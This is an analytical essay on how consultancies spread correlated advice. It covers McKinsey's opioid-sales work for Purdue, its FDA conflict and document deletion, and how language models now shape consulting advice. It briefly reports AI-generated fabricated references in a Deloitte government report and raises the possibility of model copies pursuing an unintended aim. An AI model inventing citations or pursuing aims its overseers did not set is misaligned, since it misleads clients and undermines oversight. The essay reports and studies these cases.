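McKinsey carried out 75 engagements for Purdue between 2004 and 2019 and earned about $93.5 million, an average of about $1.25 million each. McKinsey knew early on that Purdue was a risky client. Two months before McKinsey's first proposal, congressional auditors had criticised Purdue's marketing of OxyContin as overly aggressive, and federal and state authorities were already investigating the company.

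In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin by falsely marketing it as less addictive than other painkillers. Three executives, who had worked near the conference room where McKinsey's consultants sat, also pleaded guilty. Purdue accepted five years of restrictions on its marketing. McKinsey's partners kept in close touch with Purdue, and by June 2007 they were arranging to meet its new chief executive.

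McKinsey did some work that was meant to reduce abuse of OxyContin. It helped Purdue test a version that was harder to crush, which regulators wanted, and it mapped where people were abusing the drug. But this work also gave McKinsey information that makes its later advice hard to excuse.

OxyContin sales fell as soon as the new version replaced the old one in August 2010. Purdue concluded that this was largely because doctors were writing fewer prescriptions for people who abused the drug. It told its salespeople not to visit prescribers it suspected of supplying abusers, and kept a list of these prescribers called Region Zero. Their OxyContin prescriptions fell by 86% over two years. Purdue attributed about 40% of the total decline to them, and the rest came from heavy prescribers its salespeople still visited. McKinsey received a Purdue presentation on these patterns in September 2011.

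### The plan to "turbocharge" sales

In May 2013, four months after the restrictions expired, Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to sell more OxyContin. The consultants found that prescribers whom Purdue did not visit accounted for 75% of the decline in sales. They recommended ranking prescribers by how many additional prescriptions a visit was likely to produce, based on each prescriber's specialty, existing OxyContin prescriptions, use of generic drugs and willingness to change brands. Salespeople would concentrate on those at the top and have less freedom to choose whom they visited. McKinsey and Purdue built the list from the same commercial prescriber data that McKinsey had used two years earlier to look for abuse.

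McKinsey estimated that more and better targeted sales visits could be worth $220 million. It also suggested selling by mail order, because pharmacies had become reluctant to stock the drug. By then its consultants had accompanied Purdue's salespeople on some visits, and one had noted that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking. Purdue paid $7.45 million for the project and adopted much of the plan, which slowed the decline in sales.

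A ranking based on expected sales does not distinguish a doctor who prescribes a lot of opioids for good reasons, such as treating many cancer patients, from one who sells prescriptions to addicts. In January 2014 McKinsey itself warned Purdue that the list of targets still included Region Zero prescribers. Purdue replied that it had removed everyone its lawyers had placed in Region Zero, but it kept prescribers whom its staff had reported and its lawyers had not yet ruled on.

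McKinsey was still recommending visits to heavy prescribers in 2016. That June, it highlighted a clinic whose ten prescribers had written almost 29,000 prescriptions for long-acting opioids, more than the 1,261 prescribers at a teaching hospital had written. Two months earlier, prosecutors had charged the clinic's leading doctor with issuing 300,000 illegal prescriptions.

### Whose idea was it?

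Purdue's owners wanted higher sales before McKinsey proposed the plan. In April 2012 a member of the controlling family asked what managers were doing to correct the fall in sales. Four days later a McKinsey partner proposed a project, but Purdue's chief executive stopped it. In January 2013 another partner was still looking for "a creative way to breakthrough".

McKinsey admitted it knew that part of its role was to strengthen the executives who favoured aggressive marketing. When the in-house lawyer who knew most about preventing abuse pointed out mistakes in McKinsey's analysis, a partner complained to Purdue's leaders that the lawyer was "outside the process". In August 2013 the consultants presented their findings to members of the family without Purdue's senior managers in the room, and the family endorsed the findings.

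McKinsey therefore legitimized the owners' existing goal of selling more, but it also had real influence over how Purdue pursued that goal. It helped weaken Purdue's internal checks too, which may have mattered as much as the list of targets.

### Advice to other opioid makers

If McKinsey gave Purdue's competitors the same advice, this would be a case of correlated influence. McKinsey agreed that it had worked for years with three other companies on making and selling opioids, but the agreed facts do not include their names or the advice they received. Axios' *McKinsey to pay $650M in federal opioid probe* reports that a 2022 review of released documents found that McKinsey had advised drugmakers on how to increase opioid sales. Several companies therefore seem to have received advice with the same aim, but this does not show that they received the same plan.

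In 2015 McKinsey designed software called FieldGuide to automate the kind of targeting it had done for Purdue. It planned to license the software to drugmakers in general, with Purdue as the first to try it.

If competing opioid makers had all used such software, they would have sent their salespeople to many of the same doctors. Suppose each of four companies visits its top targets twice a month. A doctor would get two visits if the companies chose different targets, but eight if they all chose the same ones, and doctors already prescribing far too much would then come under the most pressure to prescribe more. The companies might all profit, but their sales visits would harm patients and the people around them.

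But drugmakers could have ended up with similar lists without a common advisor. They could all buy the data, and Purdue had already been choosing its targets by how many long-acting opioids they prescribed.

### Working for the regulator too

While McKinsey was advising Purdue, it also worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. From 2014 to 2017, McKinsey assessed Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market. The FDA paid about $5.1 million for this work.

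Before winning the Sentinel contract, McKinsey told the FDA that consultants who served it would typically wait two years before taking on a "competitively sensitive" project. Yet in December 2015 a consultant who had co-led the Sentinel work met Purdue's head of research to discuss a possible new drug, which Sentinel would have monitored. In 2016 another consultant suggested offering Purdue a colleague's expertise because knowledge of Sentinel "would be v[ery] useful for them in opioids". In January 2018, four months after McKinsey's final report to the FDA, a co-leader of the project was at Purdue's headquarters advising it on cutting costs, including the cost of complying with regulations.

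McKinsey admitted these facts and that it had not told the FDA, but maintains that the Purdue projects were not competitively sensitive. The agreed facts don't include any leak of FDA secrets, and McKinsey's interim report on Sentinel was public. Still, the FDA had relied on a promise it could not check, and McKinsey alone decided which projects the promise covered.

### Deleted records

In May 2017 a consultant warned a senior partner by text message that Purdue's executives would have to testify, and added, "Best our emails are not sucked into it." The prospect of legal trouble affected what the consultants put in writing, but at first they continued to work for Purdue.

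Martin Elling, another senior partner, had led about 30 of the Purdue engagements. On 4 July 2018, after reading that a state was suing a former Purdue director, he emailed a colleague asking whether they should do anything other than "eliminating all our documents and emails". In August he put deleting old Purdue documents on a to-do list. Investigators later found that he had removed a folder of more than 100 items from his laptop.

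McKinsey dismissed both partners in 2021. Elling pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, and in May 2025 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, two years of supervised release, 1,000 hours of community service and a $40,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Partner at McKinsey & Company Sentenced*. Raymond (2025) reported in *Ex-McKinsey partner who advised opioid maker Purdue Pharma sentenced to prison* that prosecutors had asked for a year in prison.

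### What McKinsey admitted

In December 2024 McKinsey signed a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions. This was the first time a management consultancy had been held criminally responsible for advice that led a client to commit a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*.

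Prosecutors charged McKinsey's American subsidiary with obstructing justice, because of Elling's deletions, and with conspiring to help misbrand drugs. Misbranding in the second charge covers more than false marketing. American law also treats a prescription drug as misbranded if someone dispenses it without a valid prescription, and a prescription with no legitimate medical purpose isn't valid. Purdue's sales visits led to such prescriptions, and McKinsey had helped plan the visits despite knowing the risks.

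McKinsey admitted the facts behind both charges. It also settled a civil case, in which the government made two further allegations:

- By helping Purdue to target heavy prescribers, McKinsey knowingly caused others to submit false claims to public health programmes for OxyContin that patients did not need.
- McKinsey knowingly misled the FDA about conflicts of interest.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* shows that McKinsey admitted the events behind these two allegations. But The Public's Radio reported that the company did not admit civil liability.

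McKinsey agreed to pay the federal government and Virginia $650 million in all. It had already settled with states and other claimants for $989.9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024).

| Payment | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|
| Earlier settlement with states, territories and Washington, D.C. | 642.4 |
| Other earlier civil settlements | 347.5 |
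| Federal civil settlement | 323.0 |
| Federal criminal penalty | 231.4 |
| Return of all Purdue fees | 93.5 |
| Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit | 2.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1,639.9 |

McKinsey (2024) apologised and said that it should not have done sales and marketing work for Purdue.

### Is $1.6 billion enough to deter a consultancy?

The total is about 17.5 times what Purdue paid McKinsey. At the prosecutors' press conference, transcribed in Rev's *Opioid Investigation Briefing*, an official said the $650 million was more than 85 times McKinsey's fee for the 2013 project.

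A consultancy that cared only about money would lose on average by taking such a client if penalties were 17.5 times its fees and its chance of getting caught was above about 6%. If half the fees covered costs, the threshold would be about 3%. In 2013 a partner could reasonably have thought the chance was lower than that, since prosecutors had never brought such a case. McKinsey's advice to Purdue came under scrutiny in 2020 because of a bankruptcy proceeding, according to Fierce Pharma's *McKinsey agrees to $650M DOJ settlement over opioid consulting relationship*. If Purdue had stayed solvent and out of court, the public might never have learned of the advice.

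McKinsey can also afford to pay. The total equals about nine weeks of its 2018 revenue, which Gartner put at $9.2 billion, and the federal part is spread over payments from 2024 to 2028. Ed Bisch, whose son died of an OxyContin overdose, told The Public's Radio that companies regard such fines as a cost of doing business.

The penalties may also fall on people who did not give the advice. McKinsey belongs to its partners, so the penalties reduce the income of whoever is a partner when they fall due. A partner who retired in 2015 would have shared the profits from the 2013 project and probably paid little or nothing towards the settlements. Prosecuting individuals would address this, but prosecutors charged Elling only with destroying records, not for his advice. In reply to such criticism, the Justice Department said that charges against company leaders depend on whether it has proof beyond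 a reasonable doubt.

### Why advisors are rarely liable

Consultancies' contracts usually limit how much a client can recover if the advice is bad, often to the fees for the project. They also commonly state that only the client may rely on the advice. These terms discourage clients from suing, but they do not bind prosecutors or state governments, which obtained most of the money McKinsey paid.

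Consultants can also argue that the client made the decision. Purdue did reject some of McKinsey's advice. In 2017, for example, it did not adopt the consultants' proposal to pay health insurers a rebate, perhaps $7,000, each time a patient taking OxyContin overdosed or developed an opioid addiction. But this argument was no defense to the conspiracy charge, because prosecutors needed to show only that McKinsey had knowingly joined the scheme, not that it had made the final decision.

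It is also hard to prove how much harm a piece of advice caused. Suppose OxyContin sales fell by 10% after the 2013 project but would have fallen by 15% without it. The advice then preserved sales worth 5% of the original total, but nobody can observe the larger fall. Purdue told its salespeople that the plan was one of several reasons for their large bonuses in early 2014. Prosecutors and McKinsey agreed that working out compensation for individual victims would be impracticable. Because McKinsey settled, no court had to decide in these cases how many prescriptions or deaths resulted from its advice.

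Prosecutors usually have to prove that an advisor knew it was helping a client break the law, and this is the greatest limit on criminal liability. McKinsey's emails and its earlier work on abuse supplied that proof. A consultant who recommended BCG's matrix or reengineering in good faith committed no crime, however many companies suffered. Criminal law therefore does little about an honest mistake repeated across many clients.

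Prosecutors find it easier to punish advisors for what they do to win work or hide it than for the advice itself. Eight days before the Purdue agreement, McKinsey's African subsidiary signed a deferred prosecution agreement for violating the American law against bribing foreign officials. It had bribed officials at South Africa's state-owned transport and electricity companies to win consulting contracts, and agreed to pay more than $122 million. Prosecutors did not need to show that McKinsey's advice to those companies was bad or what effects it had. Nor did the quality of the advice matter in Elling's 2025 case, since he would have been guilty of destroying the records even if the advice in them had been excellent.

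### Did clients leave?

Nobody outside McKinsey can tell how many clients left because of its work for Purdue, but the firm did not collapse as Arthur Andersen did after its conviction. The authorities may have helped prevent a collapse by deferring the prosecution, and so spared McKinsey's other clients the disruption that Andersen's clients suffered.

PwC and KPMG suffered much more visible commercial damage from their scandals in Australia than McKinsey did from its work for Purdue. The Australian scandals involved information that the government or clients had entrusted to the firms, so other clients had reason to fear the same treatment. The Purdue project mostly harmed people who were not McKinsey's clients, and a company that wants to sell more might even conclude that McKinsey is good at increasing sales. Clients may therefore punish an advisor more severely for betraying them than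 for helping a client harm other people.

Reputation eventually had some effect. McKinsey stopped advising on opioids in 2019, as lawsuits against Purdue multiplied, and later tightened its rules for accepting clients. But its opioid work ended 12 years after Purdue's affiliate pleaded guilty and six years after the plan to turbocharge sales.

### Outside review of advice

For five years McKinsey may not do any work on marketing or selling controlled substances, and its managing partner must certify under oath each year that the firm has complied with the agreement and report any violations of federal law. More unusually, a separate agreement with the health department's inspector general provides for an outsider to read the firm's advice.

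HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2024) requires a McKinsey committee to review all final recommendations from the firm's high-risk health-care projects every quarter to check that they do not help clients break the law. An independent expert then assesses this process and reviews a sample of projects, including the advice itself. McKinsey pays the expert, but the inspector general chooses the expert and can remove them. The expert is therefore more independent of McKinsey than an auditor is of the company it audits, even since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the inspector general now requires an independent compliance expert in all such agreements, along with reports on the use of generative AI.

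Reviewing a sample works best when an advisor gives many clients the same bad advice. Suppose a consultancy completes 200 projects a year and the expert picks ten at random. If five of the 200 contain unlawful advice, the sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of them. If the unlawful advice is part of a standard method that the consultancy used in 50 projects, the chance rises to 95%.

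The reviewer also has to recognise harmful advice. Much of McKinsey's advice to Purdue was about visiting "High Value Prescribers" and helping patients to fill their prescriptions, which would look like ordinary sales advice to someone who had not seen the evidence of abuse. Because McKinsey's reviewer checks whether advice is lawful, not whether it is wise, a lawful but mistaken strategy could pass every review even if McKinsey had recommended it to the whole industry.

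## Language models inside the consultancies

Consultants now use language models for some of the research and drafting that junior staff used to do. If a model makes a mistake in that work, a consultancy may pass it on to many clients, and rivals that use the same model may pass it on to theirs. Market shares would then understate how similar the advice is, as they do when rivals sell the same doctrine.

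### How McKinsey's Lilli works

McKinsey launched an internal tool called Lilli in 2023. CIO Dive reported that it brought together more than 40 sources and 100,000 documents, and that consultants could search the firm's archives or use a chat mode for outside sources. According to Analytics India Magazine, Lilli finds the five to seven items most relevant to a question and summarises them with links.

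Tools of this kind usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Software splits the firm's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It converts the consultant's question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
3. It sends the question and those passages to a language model.
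4. The model drafts an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training.

Erik Roth, who worked on Lilli, told a McKinsey interviewer that the tool was more than a retrieval system because it combined large and small models, which McKinsey had tuned to give "McKinsey-esque" answers. But Lilli's builders wrote in Fast Company Middle East that retrieval was key and that they had to rebuild the firm's knowledge base for it. Both accounts can be right if retrieval is one part of a larger system.

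Strategy firms used to rely more on phone calls between colleagues than on libraries. Suppose 50 partners have worked on hospital purchasing. Two teams that each phone one of them at random will reach the same partner 2% of the time, but two teams that ask McKinsey's AI tool, Lilli, the same question will probably get much the same documents. In practice, teams reached the same partner more often than that, because consultants tend to phone whoever is best known for a subject. *Meet Lilli, our generative AI tool* describes the search as "impartial", but an impartial search can still return the same few documents every time.

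The retrieved documents differ between consultancies. But when they don't settle a question, the model relies on its training, so consultancies that use the same model are likely to get similar answers. Keeping so much of a consultancy's work in one place also means a single security failure could expose many clients.

The available figures on use come from the firms themselves. According to Storyboard18's *McKinsey embraces AI at scale* (2026), McKinsey's head, Bob Sternfels, said the firm had about 25,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and 40,000 human staff. Eighteen months earlier, it had only a few thousand agents. A senior partner put AI-driven work at about 40% of the firm's business. Neither figure measures how much strategy advice starts as a model's draft, since some agents may hardly be used and AI-driven work probably includes installing AI systems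 for clients.

### The BCG experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes the best-known test of a language model on consultants. In the study, 758 BCG consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session. The consultants' performance counted towards their bonuses. The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

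Some of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Consultants in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. The weaker Belgian companies also gained most from hiring consultants.

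The other consultants had to decide which of three brands the chief executive of a fictional clothing company should invest in. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. GPT-4 handled the sales figures correctly but missed a clue in the interview notes, and many consultants accepted its answer.

| Group | Correct answers | Share who would have to copy GPT-4 to explain the result |
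|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 29% |

The last column shows d, the estimated share of consultants who copied GPT-4's wrong answer, assuming the rest were right as often as the group without AI. For the second row, 0.845 × (1 − d) = 0.706, so d is about 16%.

The consultants who received the training did worse, even though it included a warning about relying on GPT-4 and an example of it failing. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the training made them overconfident. The researchers chose a problem on which the advice was wrong, as Armstrong and Brodie did when they tested BCG's matrix, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 would mislead consultants in ordinary work.

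Candelon and colleagues found that GPT-4 also made consultants' ideas for new shoes 41% less diverse than those of consultants who worked without it, and that editing GPT-4's drafts added little variety. Answers also ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality for every 10% they departed from GPT-4's draft. Weaker consultants may have edited more, so editing did not necessarily cause the lower quality.

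If it did, consultants have a reason to leave a good draft alone, even though doing so gives their clients similar ideas. Several shoe companies could then enter the same neglected market and have to share its customers, much like the three chemical makers that all expanded at once.

### Results with newer models

Later models may solve the clothing case easily. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. Their tasks, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or comparing suppliers' contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Some participants worked without AI, and the rest each used one of the models.

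Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%, so a 25-minute task would take about 19.5 minutes after three years. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software. However, Merali gave participants only a text-based chatbot, so these results may understate what current models can do.

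The most surprising result is that people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used, even though models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own. Merali attributes this to people stopping once their work seems good enough. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, because participants received $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of at least 5, but nothing more for a 6 or 7. A consultancy that hopes to be hired again has more reason to aim higher.

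This result could be good or bad for variety. Participants' answers probably stayed different if they rewrote the better models' drafts, but may have been very similar if they asked a vague question and copied the reply. Merali's main results are about speed and quality, so we can't tell from them which happened.

Consultants can also use models for work they could not do before. In a later BCG experiment, generalist consultants with AI reached 86% of the data scientists' benchmark on a coding task, 49 points higher than those without AI. A client could benefit from this even without new strategic ideas, but a generalist who can't code without the model will also find it harder to spot the model's mistakes.

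Researchers have suggested using several models to get more variety. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 working paper on the BCG experiment recommended this, along with more work done by people without AI. Lennart Meincke, a researcher, says in a Knowledge at Wharton article on AI and creativity that it would be foolish not to try five models. This advice is easy to follow, but it reduces correlated errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

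### Invented references in Deloitte's reports

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report on welfare by Deloitte. The government had paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for it. AP reported that Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media the report was "full of fabricated references". The report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed a made-up quote to a federal court.

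Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report. The corrected version, published in October 2025, disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the corrected version also removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

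The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations seems to have learned of the problem from a journalist. In emails the department has released, a deputy secretary passed on the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of the day. Another email lists errors in the legal citations, including three places where Deloitte gave a court case the number of an unrelated migration case.

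Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). If so, the findings did not depend on the missing papers, and the citations served to lend authority rather than to supply evidence. The Fortune article was about a second case, a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada that allegedly contained research invented by AI.

Invented references are fairly easy to catch. Suppose 12 of a report's 120 references don't exist. A reviewer who looks up ten at random has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of the fakes, and looking up 20 raises the chance to about 90%. The reviewer has no such check for a mistaken judgement about which market will grow. That mistake is also more likely to recur in other clients' reports, because a model may repeat the same judgement, while the references it invents often differ each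 time.

The Australian case is better evidence about review than about correlated influence. Deloitte's staff and the department both let the errors through. An outside expert found them because the department had published the report, and companies rarely publish the reports they commission from consultants.

### Alliances with AI laboratories

In February 2026 OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini. OpenAI said the four firms would work with its engineers to help clients define their strategy, redesign their work and introduce AI agents. McKinsey and BCG would concentrate on strategy and organisation, and Accenture and Capgemini would also connect the agents to clients' computer systems, according to Research Live's *OpenAI teams up with consulting giants to expand enterprise AI*. Each firm is setting up a dedicated practice whose staff OpenAI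 will certify, and gets access to OpenAI's research and product teams.

In *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, Kahn (2026) describes OpenAI's partnerships with the four consultancies as part of a fight to dominate the market for business AI. TechInformed reported that OpenAI's revenue chief said the company had turned to consultancies because of their deep relationships with large companies. A laboratory can reach these companies through advisors they already use, when it might otherwise have spent years winning their trust.

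Other laboratories have made similar deals. Anthropic agreed with Deloitte in 2025 to develop products for particular industries, and Accenture has an agreement with Mistral AI, according to Mint's *AI needs management consultants after all*. Mint points out that the consultancies work with many AI companies, so no laboratory has all of their business. The deals are mainly about putting AI into clients' businesses, so they don't show which model a McKinsey team uses to write a strategy.

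Language models give consultancies a new conflict of interest. A firm that has trained and certified hundreds of staff on one laboratory's products will earn more if clients choose those products. Some pay consultants had a similar conflict because they had other services to sell. In *Management consulting is not a thin wrapper on intelligence*, Moshtagi and Kapoor advise consultancies to stay neutral between laboratories.

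The laboratories also work with clients directly. OpenAI had about 70 engineers doing this when Mint described the partnerships. At a large European bank, OpenAI and a consultancy considered eight uses for OpenAI's agents, including some in credit risk. If many banks used the same model for credit risk, its errors could affect their lending directly, without any executive asking it for advice. Anthropic also has engineers who work with clients, and it sells agents for investment banking and equity research. Moshtagi and Kapoor expect these businesses to compete with the consultancies that are now the laboratories' partners.

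### Who is the common advisor now?

If McKinsey and BCG both draft their advice with the same model, a second opinion is worth less than it seems. A check by the client's own staff is also worth less than it seems if they use that model too. The laboratory that built the model then becomes a common advisor to both consultancies and the client, though it may never meet the client or learn what the client decided.

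How much this matters depends on how often the model's judgement determines the advice. Suppose three laboratories supply the consultancies with 50%, 30% and 20% of their models (invented shares), and that a share w of all recommendations contain the model's judgement and the rest the consultancy's own. Two clients' errors coincide only if both got their advice from the same model or both got it from the same consultancy. The chance that two clients share a model is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the chance that they share a consultancy is about 0.05, from the market shares for 2018. The correlation between their errors is then

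r = 0.38w² + 0.05(1 − w)².

The table applies this to ten companies that each have a one-in-ten chance of error.

| Recommendations that follow the model | r | Standard deviation of the number of companies that err |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| All | 0.38 | 2.0 |

Consultancies could let models decide up to a quarter of their recommendations without making clients' errors more correlated, because clients of the same consultancy would then sometimes get advice from different sources. Above a quarter, the correlation, r, rises quickly. The calculation assumes that models from different laboratories make unrelated mistakes, and r would be higher if they share some mistakes.

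Better models would also lower p, each company's chance of error. If p fell from 10% to 5% while r rose to 0.38, the average number of errors would halve and the standard deviation would be about 1.4, not much more than the original 1.1.

### Human review and private data

Consultancies can reply that their staff don't just pass on what a model writes. One participant in the BCG experiment said that a human has to adapt the answer to the business. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, since consultants who edited GPT-4's ideas added little variety and many of those given the clothing case failed to correct its mistake. But the participants were junior and worked alone. On a real project, a manager and a partner would normally review the work before the client saw it.

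Reviewers will catch more errors if they work on the problem before reading the draft. Consultants without AI got the clothing case wrong 15.5% of the time, and those with GPT-4 and training got it wrong 40% of the time. If a reviewer from the first group checked a consultant from the second, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only about 6% of the time. A reviewer who reads the draft first may find it as persuasive as the consultant did.

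The argument about private data is stronger. Moshtagi, a former PwC consultant, and Kapoor point out that a company may make only a few acquisitions, while McKinsey advised on nearly 2,500 mergers and acquisitions between 2013 and 2017. A language model has no access to what McKinsey saw in those deals unless someone leaks, sells or publishes it. Moshtagi and Kapoor also argue that AI laboratories will struggle to train models in strategic judgement, because the results of a strategy take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice.

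McKinsey's private data should make its advice different from BCG's, but it does not make McKinsey's advice differ from one client to another. It may make advice to two clients more alike if both draw on the same past projects. To tailor advice to a client, the model must be given information about that client. Candelon and colleagues recommended in 2023 that companies train models on their own data, because companies that used the same model for the same tasks might otherwise perform alike. They added that many companies' data were not in good enough order for this.

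Moshtagi and Kapoor also argue that AI will not replace consultants soon because, besides analysis, clients want someone to win over managers who disagree, give a decision credibility with the board and answer for it if it fails. If this is right, consultancies may increase the influence of the models they use, because a board that would question a chatbot's recommendation may accept the same one in a McKinsey report.

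The BCG experiment didn't test whether private data keep advice distinct, because the consultants used GPT-4 rather than a tool like Lilli. A consultancy could test this by giving several teams the same business problem. Some teams would use a general model, some the firm's own tool, and some that tool with a real client's records. If teams with different clients' records made the same recommendation, the firm could check whether the clients had the same problem or whether the model's output failed to reflect the differences between them.

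## Where an AI advisor resembles a consultancy and where it does not

When a consultancy drafts its advice with a language model, its staff can check the answer before the client sees it. An executive who asks the model directly gets no such review, and a rival's executive may be asking the same model the same question. There is a good case that this will make companies' errors coincide more than consultancies ever did, and also a good case that errors will coincide less, because advice will be cheap and easy to tailor. The model's influence could also differ in kind from a consultancy's, because copies of one model might all pursue an aim that nobody intended.

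| | Strategy consultancy | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks, and how often | Senior managers, for a project of some months | Anyone on the staff, many times a day |
| Role | Recommends, then leaves | Recommends, and can also carry out the decision |
| Variation between clients | Depends on the partner, team and office | Depends on the prompt, the client's data and chance |
| Time to change all advice | Years | Days, if the developer replaces the model |
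| Source of profit | Fees and follow-on projects | Subscriptions and usage |
| Records | Reports that belong to the client, and staff emails | A log of every exchange, if someone keeps it |
| Who answers for bad advice | The client, and sometimes the consultancy | The client; the developer's position is less clear |

A consultancy's recommendation usually reaches the board as one large decision, which directors can argue about. An AI model may instead influence hundreds of small decisions that no board discusses, such as which suppliers to shortlist. AI developers could at least roughly count how often companies ask about such decisions, but outsiders can't, so we don't know how much of this advice companies follow.

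### The case for more correlated influence

If companies' decisions don't affect each other, sharing an advisor changes how errors cluster but not how many there are on average. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that the average can change too when companies compete for the same thing.

In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each company ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the other company's evaluator, or an algorithm that gives both companies the same ranking. The companies hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

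Suppose two companies in turn each hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each company's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm is better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. If both companies use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate whenever it ranks that person first or second, or 85% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the company that hires first gets the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other company, which ranks the candidates independently, has a 70% chance, so one of them hires the outstanding candidate 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time.

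| Method | Each company's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 88% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 50.5% with the algorithm, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when two companies compete to hire, each can do better with an algorithm whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it. For evaluators of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either must still be better on average than that ranking's second choice. Second, a company must be better off when the competitor that hires before it is less accurate. The same reasoning could apply to companies choosing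 takeover targets.

The loss in this example is only three percentage points, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. An algorithm that ranked the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time would succeed 90% of the time even if both companies used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models.

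Companies' errors can also coincide when they use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. After allowing for accuracy and some other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often in the smaller set and seven in the larger. Changing supplier may therefore do little to make a client's errors independent of other companies' errors.

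These percentages measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. They don't measure how often two models are wrong about the same question, so they are not estimates of r, the correlation between two companies' errors. People also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses on creative tasks were much more alike than people's. But consultants from the same few business schools may be more alike than people in general, and nobody has measured how often McKinsey and BCG make the same mistake.

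*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests why rival developers' models might give similar answers. Many of these models learn to predict the next word from overlapping collections of web pages, and developers then refine them in similar ways.

For *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) wrote 20 business dilemmas in which one option favoured a value such as safety or honesty and the other favoured a legitimate commercial aim. In one, a food company must decide whether to halt production when contamination is rising but still below the legal limit. Park put each dilemma 50 times to two small models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose the option that favoured the value in all 1,000 of its answers.

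This agreement probably comes from the training that developers use to make models safe and helpful. Park also tested two versions of Meta's Llama model. The version without that training chose the same kind of option 49% of the time, and the version with it 89%. When he added pressure to the dilemmas, such as an imminent bankruptcy, GPT's usual answer changed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one. These models seem less accommodating than consultants who endorse whatever each client's managers want.

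However, Park deliberately chose dilemmas in which developers' training would favour one side, so the models would probably agree less on ordinary business questions, such as which market to enter. The cautious answer may also have been right in many cases, and there is no harm in every food company halting production when it should.

An AI advisor's advice can also change faster, which is another reason to expect more correlation. Portfolio planning took about a decade to spread, so a cautious company could watch how it worked for others. A developer that replaces its model can change the advice to all its clients within days, although some business customers may be able to keep an older version for a while. The developer can correct a mistake just as quickly, which Hammer and Champy could not do once their competitors were selling reengineering. But the correction comes too late for clients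 that have already acted on the advice, for example by building a factory.

### The case for less correlated influence

Consultancies set a fairly low standard of independence. Several rivals sold similar matrices in the 1970s, yet when researchers applied them to the same businesses, the results seldom matched. AI models from competing suppliers may likewise give different recommendations even if their answers sound similar.

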